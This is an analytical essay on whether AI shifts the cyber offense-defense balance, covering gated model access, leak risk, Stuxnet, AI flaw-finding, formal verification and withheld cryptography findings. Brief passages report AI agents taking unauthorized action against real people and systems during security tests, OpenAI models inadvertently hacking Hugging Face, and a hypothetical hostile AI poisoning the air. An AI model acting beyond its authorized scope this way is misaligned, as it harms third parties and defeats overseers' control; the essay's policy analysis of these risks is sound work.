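Access to the best models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, and the AI companies help decide who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this a new center of power. According to Fortune, OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. Such revenue might tempt an AI company to admit a profitable customer too easily or to keep out a security firm that competes with it. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity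 that violates its policies.

Differential access fails one of Buterin's tests because it keeps people safe only if the right people are in charge. Supporters can answer that every alternative is worse. Open release would remove the gatekeepers, but attackers would get the model on the same day as defenders. Withholding the model would leave its developer as the only user.

The gatekeepers' power over a given model also fades once others have something equally good, though each new model renews it. Both companies now publish their criteria, which helps, but an applicant rejected by one can only reapply or go to its competitor. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. Such a body, with no product to sell, could settle disputes over access.

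### Leaks

The more organizations get access, the likelier it is that one of them lets an outsider in. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of doing so during the lead. The chance of at least one leak among $n$ organizations is

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

This puts the chance of a leak at about 5 percent for the first 50 Glasswing partners and 18 percent for 200. For 10,000 organizations a leak is almost certain, and Anthropic thinks far more than 10,000 defenders need access. Giving more defenders access so that fewer are left out therefore makes a leak more likely.

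The harm from a leak depends on what leaks. Glasswing's partners use the model through Anthropic's servers and never hold a copy. If a thief gets into a partner's account, Anthropic can stop the harm by noticing the misuse and closing the account. If a thief copies the model's parameters, nobody can get them back, and defenders lose their lead over that thief. Admitting more customers mostly raises the risk of account theft, while the risk of stolen parameters depends more on security inside the AI companies.

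There is some evidence that attackers already get around companies' controls. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise largely to hacking software that attackers combine with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Some of that software was intended for security testers. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, so the rise is not a sign that the most restricted capabilities have reached them. But it does show that restricting the best models fails to prevent a good deal of misuse. The reporter who found a critical WordPress flaw in six hours had used only free models.

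Checking users also doesn't help when the model itself acts without authorization. During a routine cyber test, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. The testers in such cases are the kind of people an access program is supposed to admit. A program that unlocks dangerous work for trusted users therefore needs to contain the model as well.

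### A lead that runs out before the repairs

By June, Anthropic considered finding flaws the easy part. Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and the bottleneck had moved to checking, disclosing and fixing them. Defenders lose their lead when open models catch up, whether or not that work is finished. If a partner needs three months from its first scan to the last installation, and open models trail by four to seven months, the first Glasswing partners would finish with one to four months to spare. Partners who joined in June would finish between one month too late and two months early.

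Attackers may also adopt new models faster. David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a company that lets an agent change its own systems risks shutting itself down. A head start for defenders should therefore help most where one organization can both write a fix and install it. A large cloud company can repair its own servers within days of finding a flaw, while the maker of a hospital device has to wait for the hospital to install the fix.

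Many of Glasswing's partners now use Mythos Preview to check new code before they release it. Flaws they catch at that stage never reach users, so nobody has to install a fix. This protects future software even if defenders have only a short lead over attackers, but it doesn't protect the old code that hospitals, banks and power companies already run.

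## The case that there is no single offense-defense balance

Anyone who wants to build defenses first, or to give defenders a head start, needs to know which technologies help defenders. Some scholars think that question has no general answer. Germany, for example, shifted the balance toward the attacker by reorganizing its tanks, without any new machine. A tank in an infantry division moves at the speed of soldiers on foot, but Germany put its tanks into independent Panzer divisions that could race ahead and encircle the enemy, as Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*.

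Glaser and Kaufmann defended the idea of a balance against critics who said nobody could measure it. But their ratio describes one attacker, one defender and a particular piece of territory, so it can change whenever any of these does. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), Van Evera is more willing to speak of an overall balance. He includes geography, social structure and alliances as well as weapons, and he thinks their combined effect on the risk of war is large. For example, suppose a surprise attack could turn a state's two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. The surprise could decide the war if conquest takes a 1.5-to-one advantage, but it would gain the state little if conquest takes three to one.

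### What Stuxnet cost each side

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, applied this reasoning to software in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). In her view, the balance depends mainly on each side's skill and the complexity of its task. Analysts often assume that cyberspace favors attackers, because defenders of a large system can't find every vulnerability before an attacker finds one. Slayton accepts that complexity helps attackers in this way, but *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) adds that defenders have complete access to their own systems, and that well-run organizations catch common errors early and keep their software up to date. She attributes most of the attackers' apparent advantage to their simpler goals and to bad management by defenders.

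Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, which came to light in 2010. She estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran spent only tens of millions on defense. The attack therefore cost roughly ten times as much as the defense, a large advantage for defense, and she finds that it set Iran's enrichment program back by less than three months. The biggest expense was intelligence. To damage the centrifuges covertly, the attackers had to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure inside them. Engineers tend to pass on such knowledge in person, so hackers can't simply copy it from a computer.

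The attackers may still have thought the attack was worth the money. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at about $10 billion a year. At that rate, a three-month delay would be worth $2.5 billion, several times the probable cost of the attack. The calculation is crude, but it shows why the cost ratio alone isn't enough to predict whether someone will attack. Slayton therefore compares each side's benefit minus its cost.

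Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier because it was an enormous operation against an isolated plant that was cheap to protect. Slayton replies that the case matters because many states want to do physical damage through computers, as Russia did when it blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Valeriano also expects better data from publicly known breaches and war games. Slayton doubts this because victims hide breaches and intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts. An organizer of a National Security Agency exercise told her that the staff didn't count the attempts. Her figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, so the true ratio could be well above or below 10.

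Skilled labor was the main cost for both sides in Stuxnet, and AI has since made some of that labor very cheap, as AISI's tests on simulated networks showed. AI can't as easily supply the unwritten knowledge of how a particular industrial plant works. It may therefore have cut the cost of breaking into networks much more than the cost of wrecking a specific machine.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) addresses which way AI moves the balance, not which side is ahead. This more modest question is easier to answer, although AI could still move the balance in different directions for different pairs of opponents.

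### Rivals who can both attack

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance* (2026), an essay from the blog The Course Correct, considers rivals that could attack each other. Its example uses three imaginary countries: Countryland, which has open plains; Nationplace, which is mountainous; and Stateground, which has long coasts. Each ratio gives the attacker's cost first and the defender's second.

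| Attacker | Aim | Cost of attack to cost of defense |
|---|---|---|
| Countryland | Half of Nationplace | 3:1 |
| Countryland | All of Nationplace | 1:1 |
| Countryland | Invading Stateground | 1:2 |
| Nationplace | Half of Countryland | 1:6 |

Countryland alone faces three different offense-defense balances. A small improvement in defense could backfire, because if Nationplace makes a limited invasion harder but not a full one, Countryland may decide to launch a full invasion instead.

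Now suppose that Countryland and Nationplace are rivals and either might strike first. Multiplying their two ratios gives what the essay calls the compound offense-defense balance:

$$\frac{3}{1} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The result is below 1, so the rivalry as a whole favors attack, even though Countryland is bad at attacking. The reason is clearer if $A$ and $D$ stand for each country's costs of attack and defense:

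$$\frac{A_C}{D_N} \times \frac{A_N}{D_C} = \frac{A_C}{D_C} \times \frac{A_N}{D_N}$$

The right-hand side compares what each country would pay to attack with what the same country would pay to defend itself. If Nationplace would pay $1 billion either to attack or to defend itself, Countryland has to choose between paying $3 billion to attack and paying $6 billion to defend itself.

The ratios don't prove the essay's conclusion that both countries would prefer to attack, though it may be true. A product below 1 guarantees only that at least one country finds attack cheaper than defense. If Nationplace's attack cost $4 billion and Countryland's defense cost $24 billion, the ratios would be the same, but Nationplace could defend itself for a quarter of what attacking would cost. Even one country that finds attack cheaper is dangerous, though, because its rival then has a reason to strike first.

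### Shields that make attack safer

Countryland responds by building walls along both its borders. Nationplace's ratio as an attacker improves from 1:6 to 1:1, the product rises to 3:1, and both countries now have reason to stay on the defensive. But Stateground has a secret stock of highly contagious biological weapons. It had never used them against Countryland because the disease would have spread back across the border, which the wall now prevents.

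If the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground is now 1:50, the geometric mean of the two rivalries is

$$\sqrt{3 \times \tfrac{1}{50}} \approx 0.24$$

or about 1:4. The wall has done its job against Nationplace, and yet the three countries together are in a world that favors attack. The essay leaves open whether an average is the right way to combine conflicts. Weighting them by the harm they could do would make the wall look even worse.

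The example depends on a wall that stops germs, and the essay concedes that the example fails if many people still cross the border. A real pandemic would probably get around a wall through other countries. Nielsen's example of an army that vaccinates itself before releasing a disease is more realistic and makes the same point.

Anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles, are the essay's real-world example of a destabilizing defense. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one of them builds 80 interceptors that can each stop one warhead. If the other side attacks with all its warheads, 920 get through, so the interceptors make little difference. But if the side with interceptors strikes first and destroys 90 percent of its rival's warheads, only 100 are left for retaliation, and the interceptors can stop 80 of them.

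The shield is therefore most useful to a country that starts the war. To be sure it could again land 100 warheads in retaliation, the rival would need 1,800 in total, 800 more than before, to offset 80 interceptors. It might also fire early in a crisis, before it could lose its missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972.

An interceptor can't destroy a city, so building one does not create a deflection dilemma in the strict sense. The danger is that its owner can use other weapons with less fear of retaliation. Separability doesn't remove that danger, and neither does distinguishability, because a rival can see that the interceptor is defensive and still have good reason to fear it.

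### Why the middle can be worst

Even if a defense alarms nobody, a partial improvement may not make rival states better off. Bressler and colleagues model two equal states that each choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. In the simplest version, each state has an income of 1 per period and spends a share $a$ of it on arms. In peace, the two states split a disputed prize worth $g$. A war eliminates the loser, and the winner takes everything and no longer needs an army. If $w$ is the value of victory per period after the costs of war, and $\delta$ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one, attacking a peaceful neighbor pays when the chance of winning, $p$, satisfies

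$$p > \frac{\delta(1-a) + g/2}{w}$$

When $\delta = 0.9$, $g = 0.2$ and $w = 1.05$, and arms take 10 percent of income, an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 87 percent. If arms take 40 percent, the threshold falls to 61 percent, because the attacker gives up a less valuable peace.

When defense is very strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack, and both states do well. As offense gets stronger, they must spend more on arms to keep the peace, and eventually peace breaks down. A slightly larger army makes the most difference to who wins when neither attack nor defense has an advantage. Wars fought near that point absorb the most resources and last longest. If offense becomes stronger still, wars are likely, but they are shorter and use fewer resources. The states' welfare therefore follows a U shape as offense gets stronger.

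Japan's warlords fought for more than a century, partly because none of them could conquer and hold much territory. Three successive leaders then used new weapons and better organization to unify the country, and a long peace began around 1600. In China, better siege technology helped the state of Qin end the Warring States period with nine years of conquest. These cases are compatible with Van Evera's finding that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, because easy conquest can make wars both more likely to start and quicker to end.

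Strong defense is still the best outcome in Bressler and colleagues' model, and they don't recommend making attack easier. They prefer voluntary federation to conquest. They also warn that leaders have often overestimated offense. Austria-Hungary expected a quick victory over Serbia in 1914, and Iraq expected one over Iran in 1980.

The model is a reason not to assume that each step toward stronger defense is an improvement, since a step from strong offense toward the middle could make wars longer. But this probably doesn't apply to crime, because the benefit of strong offense comes from a conquest that ends the rivalry, and ransomware attacks don't lead to one.

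### Has technology ever moved the balance?

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting how technology will change the balance, according to War on the Rocks. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, suspects there has been little change to predict. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, but hackers have not overwhelmed defenders. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's people killed in war each year varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security, so a technology that favors attack or defense may not change who wins.

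*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. The death rate covers the whole world, but the balance is specific to a pair of opponents. Strong defenses can also increase deaths by prolonging a war, as in World War I. The U-shaped result supports this objection, since wars could become less deadly as either side's advantage grows. The reply suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, far more than the four strongest groups could have controlled 100,000 years ago.

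The reply also points out that a temporary advantage may be enough. A conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror later struggles to defend itself. An AI system hostile to humanity might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. For example, it doesn't breathe, so it could poison the air without harming itself. The reply adds that the deadliest wars have killed a growing share of the world's population since 1600. A commenter answers that wars used to be local. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the local population but hardly affected the global rate, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

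Defenders also adapt. *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives the example of $10,000 worth of drones that can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. Rather than lose all its carriers, the navy will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than they do. The more damage a new weapon could do, the more it is worth spending to stop it. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that extrapolate from the price of an attack, but it holds only if a countermeasure exists and the navy has time to install it. Damage done in the meantime could be permanent, so a balance that is stable on average over the long run is only partly reassuring.

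### Statecraft, skill and resilience

The Course Correct concludes that peace depends more on statecraft than on innovation. In the example, Countryland might have done better to ally with Stateground than to build a wall. The essay still supports some defensive acceleration, but with attention to whom it would affect and how they would respond. It argues that people worried about catastrophic risks spend too much effort on defensive technology and too little on political institutions that maintain alliances, investigate dangers and neutralize threats.

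Slayton advises states to keep their hackers in practice by having them test and repair the state's own systems, since attack and defense take very similar skills. States then don't need to hoard secret vulnerabilities or keep breaking into rivals' networks. Hoarding leaves a state's own infrastructure exposed, and the break-ins make rivals more likely to strike back.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They want a broad portfolio of defenses and call resilience the most neglected part. They also think that how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology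 will, which makes institutions a source of stability, though they need serious reform.

Resilience overlaps a good deal with what Buterin wants to build. The difference is mostly about what is scarce. If technology is scarce, money should go to better filters and flaw-finders, but if the shortage is of people able to use them, hiring and training should come first.

### Attackers with nothing to defend

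Much of the case against a single balance depends on opponents who could each attack the other. A hospital is not going to attack the gang that extorts it, so there is no second ratio to multiply by. The hospital also doesn't deter the gang by threatening retaliation, and nobody fears its backups. Cheaper and better defense against criminals and lone attackers therefore helps in the straightforward way its advocates claim. The Course Correct accepts this for lone-wolf bioterrorism, where the defenders are always the same people.

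People disagree about whether a hostile AI belongs in this category. The reply to Tabarrok treats humans as the natural defenders, since they already hold what the AI would want to seize. The Course Correct argues a conflict with a hostile AI, like one with a well-funded terrorist group, might push people toward striking first.

Defenses can help victims without deterring attackers. Suppose a gang can extort $50,000 from a victim and each attempt costs $1,000. Attempts are profitable when the chance of success is above 2 percent, so defenses that cut it from 3 percent to 1 percent should make the gang stop. If AI lowers the cost of an attempt to $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in AISI's hardest test, attempts are profitable at any chance above about 0.3 percent. The gang keeps going, even though the defenses still make each attempt only a third as likely to succeed. It can also move on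 to a hospital with weaker defenses, so protection has to be cheap enough to spread widely.

Defenses built against criminals can also stop some governments. Bellovin's *The Economics of Cyberwar* describes a break-in at a US Navy network, attributed to Iran, in which the intruders apparently used SQL injection, a technique common among ordinary criminals for slipping commands into a database. Bellovin thinks defense can succeed against all but the strongest attackers.

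## Which cyberdefenses also supply the means of attack

A defense against criminals is worth less if the criminals can use it too. A hospital's backups are useless to the gang that extorts it, but a program that finds flaws in the hospital's software is as useful to the gang as to the hospital. Three tests help to tell such defenses apart:

1. **Build:** Does anyone have to construct an attack to make the defense work?
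2. **Output:** Could an attacker learn an attack from what the defense produces?
3. **Skill:** Does a person or model that gets better at the defense also get better at attacking?

If defenders have to build an attack, someone can steal it even if the defenders never publish anything. If a defense's output reveals an attack, the danger lasts from when defenders share that output until everyone has installed the fix. A skill that transfers to attack is the hardest to contain, because a model can still write new exploits after all its old ones are deleted.

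The table applies the tests to six defenses. Penetration testing means breaking into a network with the owner's permission to find its weak points. Memory-safe programming languages prevent a program from reading or overwriting the wrong part of a computer's memory, a common source of serious flaws. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a particular property.

| Defense | Build: is an attack necessary? | Output: does it reveal an attack? | Skill: does it transfer? |
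|---|---|---|---|
| AI flaw-finding with proof of exploitability | Yes, the proof is an attack | Yes, until users install a fix | Yes, almost entirely |
| Automated penetration testing | Yes, the test is a break-in | Yes, but mostly against one network | Yes, almost entirely |
| Automated patch writing | Not always, but an attack helps to test the patch | Often, because the change points to the flaw | Partly, since both require understanding the flaw |
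| Intrusion detection | No, but the detector needs examples of attacks | Little, unless attackers get a copy to practice on | Partly, since it helps with avoiding detection |
| Rewriting code in memory-safe languages | No | Little, because the whole program changes | Little beyond ordinary programming |
| Formal verification | No | No if the proof succeeds, but a failed proof can expose a flaw | Partly, since both involve working out how code can fail |

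The last two defenses do best because they remove a whole class of flaws at once, so nobody has to find each flaw and show how to exploit it.

### Proving that a flaw is real

The AI Cyber Challenge tested how well machines could find and fix flaws without human help. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025, using real programs written in C and Java. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, explains that teams scored points for finding flaws, proving they existed and patching them. In the final, seven systems ran on their own for about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the results.

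The organizers planted 70 flaws, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The systems found 54 (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. DARPA reports higher rates, 86 and 68 percent, which match a total of 63 flaws instead of 70. By DARPA's figures, the systems in the semifinal a year earlier found 37 percent and patched 25 percent.

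The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They supplied 11 patches for real flaws, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* from ARPA-H, the US health research agency. All 11 were for Java programs. The teams patched none of the six real flaws in C, though the maintainers of one program independently fixed the flaw in it.

DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152. A task could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a combination of these. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found. The cost per task is much lower, presumably because several teams got credit for the same flaw. Both figures are small compared with the largest rewards companies pay for bug reports, which run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

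The competition also showed that a system can sometimes write a patch without building an attack, since three of the 11 patches for real flaws came without a proof that the flaw existed. But DARPA suggests that finding a flaw may help a system patch it in cases where other ways of generating code struggle.

Defenders can also settle for weaker proof that a flaw exists. An input that crashes the program is usually enough to confirm the flaw and test the fix, whereas an exploit that takes over the machine mainly helps to show how urgent the fix is. A team that stops at the crash has less for a thief to steal, much as a weak asteroid deflector leaves less for an attacker to misuse. This precaution helped more when turning a crash into an exploit took rare skill. Claude Mythos Preview did it 181 times in the Firefox experiment, so a thief with a similar model could often build an exploit from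 a stolen crash input.

DARPA published four of the seven systems immediately and planned to publish the others within weeks, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. This gave software maintainers and attackers the same free tools for finding flaws. DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software, and it tracked how they worked with the maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities when the program ended in March 2026. Money for working with maintainers is well spent, because attackers can use these tools without anyone's cooperation, while defenders need maintainers to accept their repairs.

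### Break-ins, patches and alarms

Automated penetration testing does badly on all three tests, although a stolen report is less dangerous than stolen details of a flaw in shared software, because the report describes a route through one company's network and that route rarely works elsewhere. The testing program, however, works on many networks, and some of the software behind November's rise in AI-assisted attacks was originally made for security testers.

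An agent that can break into networks may break into the wrong one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

Writing patches is safer, although a published patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. A company that runs its own online service can avoid much of this danger by repairing its servers before it publishes anything. The maintainers of open-source software usually can't, because their users need to download the new code.

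Intrusion detection mostly protects without supplying an attack. An alarm about an intruder helps the network's owner and is of little use to another criminal. The detector itself can be useful to an attacker who gets a copy, though. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each new variant of an attack has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping notice. The chance that at least one of 300 variants gets through is

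$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

The failed attempts would set off almost 300 alarms on the victim's network. An attacker with their own copy of the detector can make all those attempts in secret, then use the variant that worked. Defenders therefore have a reason to keep some detectors private, whereas they lose nothing by publishing a stronger cipher.

A study from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, considers what states might do if they relied on machine-learning detectors. Attackers might break into a rival's network long before a conflict, to find a weakness in the detector or plant one during its training. Defenders might break into the attackers' networks to learn which tricks to expect. The study calls its forecast speculative, but the reasoning is plausible because such a detector can't simply be patched, since training it to resist one kind of deception can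 leave it open to another.

In *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, an essay otherwise hopeful about AI-assisted defense, Chris Rohlf (2024) notes that small states can now spy cheaply on much larger ones. If AI made networks far harder to enter, those states might fear losing that access and race to build or steal better tools. This risk is a reason for governments to talk to each other, but it does little to justify leaving hospitals and power companies easy to hack.

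### Replacing code and proving it safe

A patch changes a few lines, and an attacker can study those lines to work out what was wrong with them. A rewrite in a memory-safe language changes nearly every line, including the many that were never faulty, so an attacker who compares the two versions learns much less about where the flaws were. The programmers also don't need to find the memory flaws before they replace the program.

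Memory safety doesn't prevent other kinds of flaws. Java is memory-safe, yet 12 of the 18 real flaws in DARPA's final were in Java programs. A memory-safe program can still let a user skip the password check. It can also crash, since memory-safe programs often stop when given an impossible instruction. Rewriting the OpenBSD code in a memory-safe language might therefore have protected stored data from the flaw but still let a stranger shut down the machine. Translating old code can also introduce new mistakes, and Rohlf warns that AI models might create more places to attack than they secure.

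Formal verification can rule out more kinds of flaws. Someone first writes down exactly what the program must always or never do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets these requirements, and a separate program checks every step. The method is especially suitable for AI because nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. The checker will reject bad proofs, however many the model produces.

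Until recently, formal verification was too slow for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The two projects are only loosely comparable, since the seL4 proof covers everything the system's core does, while many useful proofs cover only one kind of failure.

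One of the new proofs concerns a library for RISC-V chips. It establishes that single-threaded test programs built from the library, meaning programs that do one thing at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing could never establish that. Even an input of just 16 bytes has

$$256^{16} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

possible values, and trying a billion of them per second would take about $10^{22}$ years. A proof covers them all by reasoning about the code.

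The guarantee does not cover longer inputs, programs that do several things at once, or programs that use the library differently from the test programs. It also does not rule out failures other than memory errors, such as sending a correct answer to the wrong person. Proofs about code usually assume that the chip and the software that translates the code for it work properly. Someone still has to check that the proven property is one that would protect people.

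Verification can also reveal ways to attack a program. If the program lacks the property, the attempt to prove it may produce an input that makes the program fail. Claude patched bugs in some of the libraries before completing the proofs, so the project had information about flaws before they were fixed. This danger is smaller than in a search for exploits, because it ends once users install the verified version. A proof that a certain attack is impossible is of little use to an attacker, who learns only that the attack won't work.

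### When the weakness is in the mathematics

Proving that a program carries out a cipher correctly gives no protection if the cipher itself is weak, which is why the cryptography findings of December 2026 are so serious. Two computers that share no secret can agree on a key over an open connection using a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. Someone who finds a fast way to reverse it may be able to read the traffic or forge a digital signature, even if none of the programs involved has bugs.

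On December 2, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use," but judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat." Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding the methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

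British officials confirmed part of this story. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said the public "should not worry about their bank account security."

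Searching for such a weakness does badly on all three tests because it produces a method of attack. The remedy, which does well on all three, is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a set of quantum-resistant replacements based on different mathematics. Operators and software companies don't need to know what was wrong with the old method, just as programmers can replace unsafe code without finding its flaws. The companies could therefore announce the repair and keep the attack secret.

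Yet asking people to fix a flaw can hint at what it is. The NSA's guidance told operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that commonly secure websites, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared these methods with those the agency still allowed. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for encryption and signatures, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also noted that the agency still allowed RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. Neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed his inference, but it fits a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, as described by Bloomingbit (December 2026), in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*.

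A hint of this kind reveals much less than a patch. The OpenBSD patch shows an attacker which number to change, while a list of suspect ciphers only shows where to start searching. But a rival with a strong model may not need much more, since knowing that a weakness exists makes a long search worthwhile. Two companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, so others will probably make them too. Secrecy is therefore useful mainly for gaining time to make the switch.

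Switching to post-quantum cryptography in 2027 will not protect encrypted messages that spies have already copied and may be able to decode later. Signatures are also harder to upgrade than encryption, because a computer that accepts both old and new signatures remains exposed to anyone who can forge the old kind. Operators therefore have to remove the old signatures as well as add new ones. Encryption is further along, and Whitehouse says about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

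Secrecy also makes it harder for operators to set priorities. The NSA wanted operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their upgrades immediately, while the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. A bank that doesn't know which of its systems are weak can't easily decide which advice to follow. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that people without solid information are panicking, and that upgrading in a panic is expensive. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. That could help operators a good deal, but each additional detail would also help someone trying to find the attack.

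### The published results

Two days before the government's announcement, Anthropic had published different results about lattice cryptography, and the two were easy to confuse. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and some questions about its points are extremely hard to answer. The main US post-quantum standards rely on that difficulty. Someone who mixed up the two announcements might conclude that the replacement was broken and wrongly put off the switch.

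The November results include a new attack on certain lattice problems, but it needs a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that this attack does not break the US standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets those standards, said it remained confident in them. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the NCSC advised organizations to keep to their existing plans.

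An earlier set of results appeared in July, in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The table compares all three.

| | July 28 | November 30 | December 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack affects | HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and a reduced version of the AES cipher | Certain lattice problems | Some cryptography now in use |
| Who found it | Anthropic, with Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, with an internal Claude model | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, with unreleased models |
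| Did they publish the method? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are systems in use at risk? | No | No | Yes, but no official source has named them |

The companies withheld attacks that threatened systems in use and published the rest. This is a sensible rule, because an attack on a cipher that nobody relies on gives criminals very little and may stop people from adopting a weak one. The attack on HAWK helped in this way. Cryptographers trust a cipher only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so searching for attacks is also part of building the defense.

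Stopping the search for weaknesses in ciphers therefore has a serious drawback. Citing a Reuters report, Constantin (2026) says in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. The NSA is considering rules that might require researchers to have security clearances and might give the government a first look at their findings. The rules could also limit commercial use of AI to find these weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

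Pausing this research resembles Sagan's advice not to build the deflector, but the capability will probably exist anyway. Soghoian argues that telling AI companies to stop the research is unwise and won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A short pause to secure the findings is easier to defend than a long one, which would leave fewer friendly researchers testing the replacement ciphers for weaknesses while adversaries kept trying to break them.

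### Removing offense from a general model

The companies in these cases used general models, so the same system that writes a proof or translates old code may also be able to write an exploit. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to reduce that ability in its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro before release by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

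The filter therefore removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model would have gained, or about a sixth. One likely reason it didn't remove more is that much of hacking is ordinary programming, and Mythos Preview became good at writing exploits partly by becoming good at programming. Even if a company deletes descriptions of attacks, a model that understands what a program does can often work out how to make it fail.

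The smaller score could still matter in a long attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and treat each score as the chance of completing one step. The chance of completing all ten is then

$$0.905^{10} \approx 37\% \qquad\qquad 0.81^{10} \approx 12\%$$

so the filter cuts success by two thirds. If the attacker can try each failed step once more, the chances rise to about 91 and 69 percent, and most of the protection is gone. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model may fail the same one every time. But the example suggests that filtering works better when defenders notice failed attempts and respond to them, as an alert security team would.

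Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, so users can also train it further. Corsi and colleagues call this property modifiability and list it among the factors that determine whether a system mostly helps attackers or defenders. Someone with training material on attacks and enough computing power could try to teach the model what Moonshot left out. How much protection remains depends on how much this training costs, and a well-funded government would probably find it easier than a small gang.

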